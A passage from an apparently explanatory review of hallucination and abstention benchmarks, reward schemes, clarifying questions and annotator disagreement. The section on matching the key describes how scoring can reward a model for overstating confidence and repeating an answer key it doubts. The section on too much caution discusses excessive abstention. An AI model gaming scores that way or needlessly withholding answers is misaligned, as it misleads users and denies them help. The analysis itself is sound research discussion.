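Stating the penalty may have even less effect on other kinds of question. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told eleven leading models about penalties of 1, 5, 25 or 100 for wrong answers on tests of school maths, medicine and graduate-level science. At a penalty of 100, answering is worthwhile only above 99% confidence. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and still got more than 10% of answers wrong. In the SimpleQA experiment, by contrast, models abstained more at higher thresholds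 in all but one case. The difference may come from the questions, since it is probably easier to notice that a Mexican vice president is unfamiliar than to notice a mistake in one's algebra.

### What the scoring leaves out

In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues admit that their definition of error uses only the question and the response. They imagine a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. Whether the answer is an error depends on "hidden context" that neither the model nor the grader has. The question about the dog on prednisone has the same problem, because no answer key can establish whether "Give her 50 mg" is right without her weight.

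They also call the division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy". It ignores how serious an error is, and it has no place for a hedge, a clarifying question or an answer that leaves out a doubtful detail. "Multiply her weight in kilograms by five" has to go into one of the three categories, and the next section covers how tests of abstention such as AbstentionBench classify it. They defend the division on the grounds that three categories are better than two. That is fair, but it still lacks the categories that contested questions need most.

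### How datasets avoid contested questions

Test-makers can avoid these problems by choosing their questions carefully. For SimpleQA, released in 2024, OpenAI required each question to have a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time. Writers had to ask "which city" or "which year" rather than "where" or "when", so that two different answers could not both be right. A second person then answered each question independently, and OpenAI kept only the questions on which the two agreed. This makes the test easy to mark, but a high score is no evidence of how a model handles disputed questions, because OpenAI removed them.

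TruthfulQA, a test from 2021, has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, because models of that period often repeated falsehoods they had learned from human text. One question asks what happens if you swallow chewing gum. The test counts a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so a claim that is true only within a belief system or tradition counts as false. For example, "Noah took two of each animal" is false unless the answer adds that this happens in a story. "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so the test measures separately whether answers are informative.

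The literal standard is reasonable for questions about astrology but much less helpful for whether eating meat is wrong, because Mackie, Gibbard and a moral realist would disagree about what is literally true. The test's makers mostly avoided such questions. Developers have since used the data for training as well as testing, and this has had political effects that a later section describes.

Alansari and Luqman (2026), in *HalluScore*, built an Arabic test and dealt with questions that were hard to judge both by excluding them and by making rules for them. They began with 1,500 questions and removed any that were ambiguous, asked for opinions or had conflicting answers in reliable sources. They also dropped law, because laws differ between countries and a single correct answer would be hard to define. Of the 1,153 questions that passed their checks, they kept only the 327 on which at least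 three of 17 models hallucinated, then wrote 500 similar ones. The final 827 questions are therefore unusually difficult, so the hallucination rates, from 25% for GPT-5 to 85% for the Arabic model Noon, are not estimates of how often these models mislead ordinary users.

The question set still contains some of the questions it was meant to exclude. One is about which side of the road you should drive on, and the answer depends on the country. Twenty are in a category called "subjective", including "What is the color of happiness?"

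People marked every response by hand, using written rules. Under these rules, a made-up fact in reply to an ambiguous or unanswerable question is a hallucination, as is any answer that includes a phrase such as "many people believe". A wrong answer given with visible doubt counts as a plain error instead. "I don't know" and cautious answers are not hallucinations.

The last rule is presumably meant to catch models that repeat a myth while disclaiming responsibility for it. That is a real fault, and the rule probably does little harm on a question about vampires. But it penalizes the wording whether or not the claim is true. "Many people associate happiness with yellow" is a sensible reply to the question about color, and the rule appears to make it a factual hallucination. The problem would be worse if someone used the rule for contested questions, because a grader would have to mark "Many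 people believe that eating meat is wrong, and many disagree" as false even though it is true.

High agreement between annotators cannot reveal this sort of problem. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) reports that two annotators who labelled the HalluScore responses reached a Cohen's kappa between 0.94 and 0.98. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. Two people who both apply the "many people believe" rule faithfully will agree every time, even if the rule is bad.

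### Different rules under the same label

*Halluscoring 2026* describes a competition to build programs that detect hallucinations. Its organisers combined two Arabic datasets, HalluScore and HalluTruthQA, which define hallucination differently, so a program trained on both is taught two definitions of the same term. Suppose a model names the right battle but adds the wrong date. Under the HalluTruthQA guidelines, the whole response is a hallucination because one false detail is enough. Under the HalluScore guidelines, the response is labelled "no hallucination", and the annotator records the false part separately.

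Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how much a difference in definitions can matter. They collected answers from three small models to 300 questions from three existing datasets, including TruthfulQA. One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, counting an answer as a hallucination only if it contradicted the reference answer or contained a specific false claim. A second person labelled 300 of them, and agreement between the two was 0.81 (kappa).

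Next, language models labeled the same answers under different instructions. One prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference answer did not support. Another prompt included the explanation that a claim can be absent from the reference without being contradicted by it. If the reference is "Paris" and the response is "Paris, the capital of France", the extra words are a hallucination only under the first prompt. "Paris, founded in 1887" is a hallucination under both.

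The choice of prompt had a large effect on some graders. With the stricter prompt, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 144 of the 300 answers from one model, and its kappa with the human labels was 0.02, barely better than chance. With the other prompt, it wrongly flagged 40 and missed 17, and its kappa was 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa on the same answers only rose from 0.69 to 0.71, seemingly because it applied the strict instruction more loosely. A more capable grader therefore doesn't guarantee better labels, and a published hallucination rate may depend on one sentence in the grader's prompt.

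As Valjakka and colleagues point out, the strict prompt is right for grading a model's summary of a document. It works badly when the test is about the world and the reference answer is only a few words long. Suppose the reference answer to the drinking question is "Yes". The response "Yes for cancer, though researchers disagree about the heart" contains a claim that the reference does not support, so a strict grader would penalise the most informative part.

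They also tried a longer prompt with a rule that any confident, specific claim is a hallucination when the reference declines to answer, for example with "I have no comment". On the meat question, that would make both "yes" and "no" hallucinations. This is even-handed, but someone still has to decide which questions get "no comment" as their reference.

### Training that rewards honest doubt

Ordinary RLVR has the same flaw as accuracy scoring: a wrong answer costs no more than an "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. Mohamadi and colleagues propose a small change that they call Reinforced Hesitation, with three possible rewards:

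- +1 if the answer matches the key
- 0 if the answer is "I don't know"
- −λ if the answer is anything else

The penalty λ plays the same role as L, so a model that maximises its reward will answer only when its confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ).

*TruthRL* (2025) explains why the third value matters during training. A common training method samples several responses to one question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model gives three wrong answers and one "I don't know". With two-valued rewards, all four get 0, so the model learns nothing. If wrong answers get −1 and "I don't know" still gets 0, the average is −0.75, so "I don't know" is reinforced. In the *TruthRL* experiments, two-valued rewards quickly drove abstention to nearly zero, while three-valued rewards preserved it.

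Mohamadi and colleagues first tested their method on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, a small model got about 15% of puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles but 60–95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles partway through training, before the rate fell to about 10%. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

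On competition maths problems, raising the training penalty for wrong answers from 0 to 10 cut them from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model then declined about a third of the problems, including many it could have solved. Whether that is an improvement depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalised when the model is used. If each one loses 10 points, the model trained without a penalty averages about −0.25 points per problem and the model trained with the penalty about +0.35. If wrong answers lose no points, the model trained without a penalty is clearly better.

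Only the words "I don't know" count as doubt under this reward. A model that replied "it depends on her weight" would be marked wrong unless the answer key contained those words.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, let the model express degrees of doubt. It gives an answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 if it does not. The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to judge forecasts of rain. A correct answer with full confidence earns 1. A wrong answer earns −1 with full confidence and 0 with none.

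Suppose a model gives an answer that has probability p of matching the key, and states confidence q. The expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q equals p, and the expected reward is then p². For an answer with a 70% chance of matching, the expected reward is 0.49 if the model states 70%, but only 0.40 if it states 100%. Since p² rises with p, choosing the answer most likely to match the key also maximizes the expected reward.

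Not every scoring rule preserves that second property. The logarithmic score, which forecasters often use, also rewards honest confidence. But with a logarithmic penalty, a model whose best answer has a 30% chance of matching earns about −0.31 on average if it reports that confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. Under the Brier reward, the honest attempt earns 0.09 on average and the deliberate error still earns 0.

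Damani and colleagues trained a model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Ordinary training left an average gap of 37 percentage points between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Their new reward cut this to 3 points, and accuracy barely changed (62.1% against 63.0%). On six unfamiliar datasets, the gap was 46 points after ordinary training and 21 with the new reward. This is a big improvement, but a 21-point gap is still too large to trust the model on questions such as drug dosages.

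### Scoring rewards a match with the key

In all these formulas, p is the probability that an answer matches the key, and no term represents whether the answer is true. Kalai and colleagues make this explicit by defining the model's beliefs as probabilities over possible graders. Damani and colleagues prove that the best confidence to state is the probability of agreeing with the dataset's answer. For birthdays, the difference between matching the key and being true is harmless, because whoever wrote the key could look up the date.

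Suppose a model is asked "Does moderate drinking harm health?" and, based on the evidence, assigns "yes" a 50% probability of being correct. It has also learned that health test writers usually copy their answer keys from a public agency that advises against any drinking, so it assigns a 90% probability that the key is "yes". The test has a 75% confidence threshold and a penalty of 3 for wrong answers.

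If the model goes by the evidence, it should abstain and score 0. But "yes" has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so the scoring rewards a flat "yes" from an undecided model. The Brier reward also favors overstated confidence, because answering "yes" with 50% confidence scores 0.65 on average, while 90% confidence scores 0.81. The trained model would tell users that it was 90% sure, and it would be perfectly calibrated on a test with keys from the same agency.

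If the test-makers switched to an agency that considers light drinking harmless, the best answer would become "no", even though nobody had learned anything new about alcohol. It isn't even clear that the meat question has a true answer. If Ayer was right that moral claims are neither true nor false, "eating meat is wrong" has no probability of being true, but it still has a probability of being in the key, so answers can be scored in the same way.

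Answer keys are usually right on a test like SimpleQA, so predicting the key is nearly the same as predicting the truth. This is true only for questions that test-makers can verify, which is why they worked hard to exclude the others.

A better reply is that answer keys could disagree. If the key was "yes" on half of all health tests and "no" on the other half, each answer would have a 50% chance of matching, and at a confidence threshold of 75% the best policy would be to abstain. Penalties would then produce the desired response to an evenly divided question. But this works only if the keys are as divided as the experts, and test-makers who all consult the same agency will produce keys that agree. A test-maker could also write "experts disagree" into the key, but this would reward models only for recognising disputes that the test-maker had recognised.

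None of these experiments tested this argument about incentives. They used puzzles, maths and factual questions whose answer keys were almost always right, so a model gained little by distinguishing the key from the truth. A model that sees only a few contested questions in training may never learn to predict what the question writers think. However, the puzzle experiments show that models can learn quite precisely when an answer will be rewarded, so a developer who adds thousands of contested questions with one-sided keys would give models an incentive to learn whose answers to repeat.

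## Should a model answer, ask or abstain when a question is underspecified?

A response can match the answer key and still be unhelpful to the person who asked, because the key may be based on a different reading of the question from theirs. When a question is underspecified, a model can guess what the asker meant, ask them, or decline to answer, and any of these can be a mistake.

### What is missing?

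Kirichenko and colleagues separate missing context from unclear intent. An owner who asks how much prednisone to give her dog without stating its weight has a clear question but has left out context. The intent is unclear when someone asks "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", because they might want either "anagram" or "dyslexia".

The second question comes from AmbigQA, a dataset that Min and colleagues built in 2020 from web search queries. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) reports that Min and colleagues found ambiguity in over half of the queries. Many askers probably don't notice it. Another question in the dataset is about the most common type of rock in Earth's crust, and the asker probably didn't know that the answer is granite under the continents and mafic rock under the oceans.

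A clarifying question can reduce uncertainty about what a user means, but it can't settle a question whose answer is uncertain. If a user asks whether moderate drinking harms health, a model can ask how much they drink and which diseases worry them, but epidemiologists may still disagree about the answer to the clarified question.

### Five ways to respond

Suppose someone asks whose face is on the ten-dollar bill, without naming a country. A model could:

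- pick a reading without mentioning it ("Alexander Hamilton")
- state its assumption ("On the US bill, it's Alexander Hamilton")
- answer for each reading ("Alexander Hamilton on the US bill, Viola Desmond on the current Canadian one")
- ask ("Which country's bill do you mean?")
- abstain ("I don't know")

### When is it worth asking?

Suppose the model assigns a 70% probability to the asker meaning the US bill and 30% to the Canadian one, and can answer correctly for either. As in the last section, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. Asking which bill they mean deducts c points for the asker's time and patience, and the model then answers correctly.

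| Response | Average score, no penalty | Average score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer for the likelier reading | 0.7 | 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 |
| Ask, then answer | 1 − c | 1 − c |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, the model should ask rather than guess if c is below 0.3. With a penalty of 3, guessing is worse than abstaining, so the model should ask if c is below 1 and abstain otherwise.

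The model may also be unsure of the answers. Let p be the probability of the likelier reading, and a the probability that the model answers correctly once it knows the reading. Guessing then scores pa − (1 − pa)L on average, and asking scores a − (1 − a)L − c. Asking is better than guessing when

c < a(1 − p)(1 + L)

So asking is worth more when the readings are evenly balanced, when the penalty for mistakes is high and when the model is likely to know the answer. If a is only 0.7 and the penalty is 3, even an answer to the clarified question scores −0.2 on average. The model should then say "I don't know" without asking, because it couldn't use the asker's reply.

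Stating the assumption changes the result because the asker can see when the model has misunderstood. If this reduces the loss for a wrong guess from 3 to 0.5, guessing scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55 on average, and asking is better only if c is below 0.45. Answering for both bills would probably be better still, since it takes only a few more words. A model can't list an answer for every possible weight of a dog, but it can give the formula.

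The ambiguity doesn't matter if both readings have the same answer. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the tallest building in the world, which may be the same whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor.

A test that ends after one response gives a clarifying question no more credit than "I don't know", which is equivalent to setting c at 1. If the test also has no penalty for errors, guessing scores 0.7 and asking scores 0, so training a model on such tests encourages it never to ask.

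### Why confidence is a poor guide

To apply this rule, a model needs an estimate of how likely each reading is. Its confidence in its answer is a poor substitute. Researchers usually measure confidence by the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, by sampling several answers and checking whether they agree, or by prompting the model to state its confidence.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, compared 16 such measures on five non-reasoning models. They built 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single correct answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," has several correct answers, any of which is acceptable. They removed a detail from the third so that nobody could answer it without clarification.

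Each measure of uncertainty was scored by discarding the answers it rated most doubtful first and checking how much the quality of the rest improved. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means a random one. The best measure scored 0.64 on questions with one answer, but 0.39 on questions with several answers and 0.43 on a mixture of single-answer and ambiguous questions. Asking models how sure they were scored 0.61, 0.26 and 0.42 on the same three sets.

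A model can look uncertain because a question has several valid answers. Suppose a model is asked to name a desert animal and is equally likely to name any of eight. The probability of "camel" is 1/8, and a standard measure of uncertainty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability, is about 2.1. If the model gives a date with 60% probability, the same measure is about 0.5. The model looks about four times as uncertain about the camel as about the date, although any of the eight animals would be correct.

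Ambiguous questions have the opposite effect. The models almost never asked for clarification and usually answered only one reading. If a model answers "Alexander Hamilton" ten times out of ten, its probabilities and consistency will both look excellent, but they only show that it can answer correctly for the US bill, not that the asker meant that bill.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues also found that uncertainty predicts errors well on clear questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones. They therefore estimate whether a question is ambiguous and use that estimate when predicting errors. With one common measure of uncertainty, this raised the ranking score of a 14-billion-parameter model from 0.42 to 0.51 on AmbigQA, and from 0.64 to 0.76 on a trivia dataset.

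One of their examples shows how much depends on the answer key. The question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has two accepted answers: 256 in total, or 21 before the difficulty stops rising. A predictor based only on uncertainty gave the model's answer a 73.8% chance of being wrong, while theirs gave it a 0.0% chance. Their estimate is better if either number counts as correct, but a player who wanted the total and was told "21" would get the wrong answer.

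The problem is more obvious in another of their datasets, which includes disputed yes/no questions such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" Both "yes" and "no" count as correct for these questions, so all five models scored 100% on them, compared with 17% to 56% on the undisputed questions. Accepting either answer avoids favoring one side, but it can't detect when a model presents one side as settled.

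### Counting the readings

Nahum and colleagues propose measuring a question's ambiguity from its possible readings, without generating answers. A model lists clarifications, groups those that mean the same thing, and may estimate how likely each group is. The ambiguity score is the entropy of these probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Two readings with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 give a score of 0.88 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split and 0 for a single reading.

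They argue that a model's answers can be misleading about whether a question is ambiguous. If a model knows when the American version of *The Office* ended but not the British one, it may give the American date for both, which makes "When did *The Office* end?" look like a clear question. A model may also give different answers when a clear question is rephrased, which makes the question look ambiguous.

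On three datasets, their best method reached an average AUROC of 0.633, slightly above the 0.609 of the best method that used answers. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen ambiguous question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clear one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0.633 is still a weak result. Their method also used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens (the word fragments that models produce).

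I think a model deciding whether to ask for clarification should consider whether the possible readings lead to different answers. The method would rate the question about the tallest building as ambiguous even if every reading led to the same building. Nahum and colleagues acknowledge this but note that the difference between readings could matter later in the conversation. That is a reason for the model to keep track of the ambiguity, but it usually doesn't justify interrupting the user.

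A model that asks also needs to know what to ask about. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) divides the uncertainty in a question among its ambiguous phrases. In the paper's example, a man in a suit has "walked into the bank", and the user asks whether he wanted to deposit money. The man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a financial institution or a riverbank. The phrases interact, because learning that he is a bank robber also rules out the riverbank.

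Suppose that clarifying both phrases removes 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer, clarifying only "the man" removes 0.8 and clarifying only "the bank" removes 0.6. "The man" contributes 0.8 if clarified first and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 if clarified second, an average of 0.6. "The bank" contributes 0.6 if clarified first and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 if clarified second, an average of 0.4. These averages, which add up to 1 bit, are called Shapley values and come from a game theory method for dividing a joint payoff. If the model can ask only one question, though, it should compare how much uncertainty each phrase removes when clarified alone, 0.8 against 0.6, because the other phrase will stay unclarified.

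### Two reasons to hold back

A model may need to abstain because its answer would be wrong or because the question has no proper answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tests whether one confidence score can detect both problems. For each of five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, Wagner sorted questions into those the model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly and those nobody could answer.

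The model's confidence in its answer separated correct answers from wrong ones fairly well (AUROC 0.64 to 0.84), but only weakly separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones (0.54 to 0.67). A simple classifier that used the model's internal activations separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly (0.97 to 0.99).

That last result is less impressive than it looks, because the unanswerable questions came from different sources than the answerable ones and used different vocabulary. A classifier that used only the words of the question reached 0.87. Wagner therefore also used real questions from Reddit, about a quarter of which rest on a false presupposition. On these questions, the classifier that used activations reached only 0.69 to 0.73, the one that used only words reached 0.59, and confidence reached 0.50 to 0.58. The models answered questions with false premises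 about as fluently as sound ones, much as people say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark.

A model told to check premises challenged sound and false ones alike, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. Giving the instruction only when the model's activations suggested a problem tripled the share of challenges that were justified.

Wagner also capped the rate of answering unanswerable questions at 15% and the rate of wrong answers at 50%. With a separate threshold for each problem, an 8-billion-parameter model could meet both limits while keeping 75% of its correct answers, compared with only 31% with a single confidence threshold. These experiments covered unanswerable questions and false premises rather than ambiguous wording, but the ten-dollar question has the same structure, since a model can be certain about Hamilton without having grounds to assume that the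 asker meant the US bill.

### AbstentionBench

The broadest test of abstention is AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues released in 2025. They shortlisted 82 existing datasets, kept 17 and made three more by deleting the background from maths and science problems. The resulting 20 datasets contain over 35,000 questions, which they sorted into six scenarios:

- the answer is unknown
- the question has a false premise
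- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the question is subjective
- the context lacks a necessary detail
- the asker's intent is unclear

The study's main measure is recall, or how often a model abstained when it should have. The best of the 20 models, Qwen 2.5 32B, averaged 71%. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on medical questions with the patient's details removed. Size made little difference, as Llama 3.1 scored 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion.

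The best-known result is that training models to reason reduced abstention by an average of 24 percentage points across two pairs of models. DeepSeek R1 Distill scored 46%, against 66% for the Llama model it was built on, and s1.1 scored 43%, against 71% for the Qwen model it was built on. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, scored 66%, but it had no matching version without reasoning for comparison.

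They tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, to see which stage was responsible. In the preference training stage, the model learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

| Stage | Accuracy, 8B | Abstention recall, 8B | Accuracy, 70B | Abstention recall, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
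| After preference training | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| After RLVR | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |

RLVR lowered recall by only one or two points on average, much less than the difference between the reasoning models and their counterparts. However, the smaller model became worse at recognising questions with missing context after training, with a sharp drop during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training examples contained too few such questions.

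When s1.1 reasoned for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed flat on one maths dataset and fell on another. The reasoning often expressed uncertainty that was missing from the final answer. An instruction describing when to abstain did increase abstention, with little unnecessary caution.

### What does the test count as success?

A small language model graded whether each response was an abstention. It agreed with human labels on 88% of a 150-response test set, making about 18 mistakes. Its instructions included the dataset's label for whether the tested model should abstain, with a warning that the label might be unreliable. If the grader relied on this label, it would accept borderline responses as abstentions on the questions where abstention earned credit, which would inflate the scores.

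The broad definition of abstention is a bigger problem, because a model can pass by adding "it may depend" to a wrong answer. The reply "Multiply her weight in kilograms by five" might or might not count as an abstention, because the definition includes partial answers but the grader's instructions exclude a single answer without a caveat. "I'd need her weight, but multiply it by five" would almost certainly count, although it gives the owner the same help.

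The test also counts a direct answer to a subjective question as a failure. If a user asks whether Matisse is better than Picasso and the model picks Matisse, it fails, even though Kölbel would say that a person who gave that answer might not be mistaken. The same rule applies to moral dilemmas from the MoralChoice dataset that have no generally accepted answer. There are good reasons to want a chatbot used by millions of people to present several views on such questions, but a model that gives only one is breaking a policy about how it should behave, not failing to reason about uncertainty.

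Abstention may not always be the right response to an ambiguous question. Kirichenko and colleagues left out questions whose answer depends on the date, because these usually have more than one answer rather than none. They kept questions whose answer depends on the country, although the same argument seems to apply to them. In both cases, the best response may be to answer the most likely reading and state the assumption.

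### Training models to stop

The models tested in AbstentionBench are now old, but later work suggests that newer models have the same problem. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, found that leading models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of underspecified questions. Models often detected that information was missing but answered anyway. After reinforcement learning on questions with missing premises, one Qwen model detected the missing information in 77.8% of cases but abstained in only 63.6%.

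One proposed solution is to train the model to decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it is not. Models trained this way abstained nearly every time they detected missing information.

However, the reward encourages guessing. On a well-specified question, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1, so a model that understands the question but doesn't know the answer should guess. Kalai and colleagues blame this incentive for hallucinations. Gu and colleagues also define a question as underspecified unless the information supports exactly one answer. By that definition, a model should decline to name a desert animal, because more than one answer is correct.

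*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, September 2026) compared how reasoning models and people handle unanswerable questions. The 83 people analysed recognised these questions more often than chance, and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. The models abstained less reliably than people and tended to write more when a question was unanswerable, although they typically needed no more than about a quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing.

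The new reward penalises whatever comes after that point:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer or an appropriate abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences of reasoning, and k is the first sentence that identifies the missing information. Suppose a model identifies the missing information in sentence 10 and eventually abstains. It scores 0.625 if it writes 40 sentences and about 0.92 if it stops after 12.

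The paper's abstract gives an average gain in abstention of 14.7%, while its results section gives 17.5 percentage points. Reasoning became 44% shorter, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. But rewarding accuracy alone also improved abstention, with almost no loss on answerable questions. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, which may have mattered more than the efficiency bonus. The experiment tested only models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters.

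People and models also made different mistakes. When people answered questions that were supposed to be unanswerable, they often answered for their own situation, so they might name their own country's leader when asked "Who is the prime minister?" Models were more likely to invent a typical value for a missing number and calculate with it. The human guess is often what the asker wants, but a drug dose calculated from an invented number could be badly wrong.

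Reasoning training can raise or lower abstention, depending on the prompt. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on maths and used AbstentionBench to measure its recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which it abstained. When the prompt told the model to abstain where appropriate, recall fell from 59.5% before training to 49.9% after. Without that instruction, recall rose from 38.7% to 45.2%. First teaching the model to judge which of two pieces of reasoning was more trustworthy improved its maths. It also raised its abstention score, which combines recall with avoiding needless abstention, by 5.6 points over maths training alone.

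### The cost of too much caution

A model that declines every question avoids hallucinating but is useless. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, found that GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of its questions. Declining can still be worthwhile when it replaces hallucinations rather than acceptable answers. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave acceptable answers 38.8% of the time, but Llama abstained more often and hallucinated on 30.0% of questions, compared with 58.7% for Gemma.

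Newer models differ widely in how often they abstain. In October 2026, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues gave eight of them 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with "I abstain from answering" as an option (*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, 2026). When the correct answer was available, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained 36% to 49% of the time and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time. Wilcox and colleagues then replaced the correct answer with a wrong one. An ideal model would go from never abstaining to always abstaining, but abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average. Only Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra showed a statistically significant change, with increases of about 11 points.

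Wilcox and colleagues call it "false abstention" when a model abstains although the correct answer is available. That label is too harsh for a model that doesn't know the answer. ChatGPT Astra had the highest overall score, and its figures imply that it was right roughly nine times in ten when it chose to answer a question that had a correct option, so much of its caution may have been justified. The questions were clear ones about obscure findings, so the results are weak evidence of how the same models handle ambiguity.

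The penalty for caution depends on how accurately a model can identify ambiguous questions. Suppose 20 of 100 questions have two possible readings, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the other 80 are clear. The model can answer every question correctly once the intended reading is clear. The penalty is 3 for a wrong answer and 0.25 for asking for clarification.

| Policy | Total score |
|---|---|
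| Never ask | 76 |
| Always ask | 75 |
| Ask about half of the ambiguous questions and 30% of the clear ones | 79.5 |
| Ask about exactly the ambiguous questions | 95 |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.63 allows roughly the third policy, which is only slightly better than never asking. Most of the clarifying questions under that policy would go to people who had already been clear.

Stating an assumption depends less on detecting underspecified questions accurately, because an unnecessary "on the US bill" barely slows the reader. If the model stated its assumption every time, with a penalty of 0.02, and this reduced the loss from a wrong guess to 0.5, it would score 89. This is a good default for trivia, but it is riskier for the dog question, because a worried owner may read "50 mg" and skip "for a 10 kg dog". In that case the model should give the formula and ask for the dog's weight.

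## Why do human annotators disagree, and when is disagreement a mistake?

Companies and research groups often build answer keys by paying annotators to answer thousands of questions, such as whether a comment is offensive or which of two chatbot replies is better. They usually keep only the majority's answer. This does little harm if the outvoted annotators made careless mistakes, but on a contested or underspecified question, their answer may be as reasonable as the majority's.

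### What a majority vote hides

Suppose 60% of a population would give a comment label A ("offensive") and 40% would give it label B ("not offensive"). A random panel of five returns B if at least three of its members choose B. The probability of that is

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.317

or about 32%. A model that always gave the population's majority view would therefore lose marks on about a third of such items.

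| Share of the population choosing A | Panel of five returns B | Two panels store different labels | Panel is split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32% | 43% | 91% |
| 70% | 16% | 27% | 83% |
| 80% | 6% | 11% | 67% |
| 90% | 1% | 2% | 41% |

With a 60–40 split, a panel of 101 people would return B only about 2% of the time. A larger panel makes the stored label more stable, but the label still doesn't record that 40% disagree.

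### Dawid and Skene's model of error

A majority vote also treats all annotators as equally reliable. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses this problem in medical records, where doctors may record different things about the same patient and nobody knows the true answer. The method starts with a rough guess at the true answers and uses it to estimate how often each doctor makes each kind of error. It then uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

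Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which the majority is probably wrong. Two annotators choose a rare label, which is correct for 20% of items, and a third chooses the common one. The first two often use the rare label by mistake, on 40% and 30% of the items where the common label is correct. When the rare label is correct, they choose it 75% and 65% of the time. The third annotator chooses the common label on 80% of the items where it is correct and on 10% of those where it is not. The two possibilities have these weights:

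- rare label: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- common label: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

The rare label won the vote two to one, but its probability of being correct is only 0.00975/0.08655, or 11%.

The method assumes that every item has one true label. Suppose seven of ten annotators apply a lenient standard of offensiveness and three apply a strict one, all with perfect consistency. Because the model cannot represent a second standard, it will most likely treat many of the three strict annotators' labels as false alarms and give their labels less weight.

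### What kappa measures

Researchers usually check the quality of labels with an agreement coefficient such as Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (A − C)/(1 − C)

A is the share of items on which two annotators agree. C is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random.

Suppose two annotators are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. On a yes/no task they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items. If half the comments are offensive, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. If only 5% are offensive, chance agreement rises to 76% and kappa falls to 0.25, although the annotators are as accurate as before. (Passonneau and Carpenter put kappa at −0.053 in this case, but they use the 90% accuracy as if it were the rate of agreement.)

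Annotators who share a mistake can also have a high kappa, as with HalluScore's rule about "many people believe". Two annotators who were wrong about every item on a yes/no task would have a kappa of 1.

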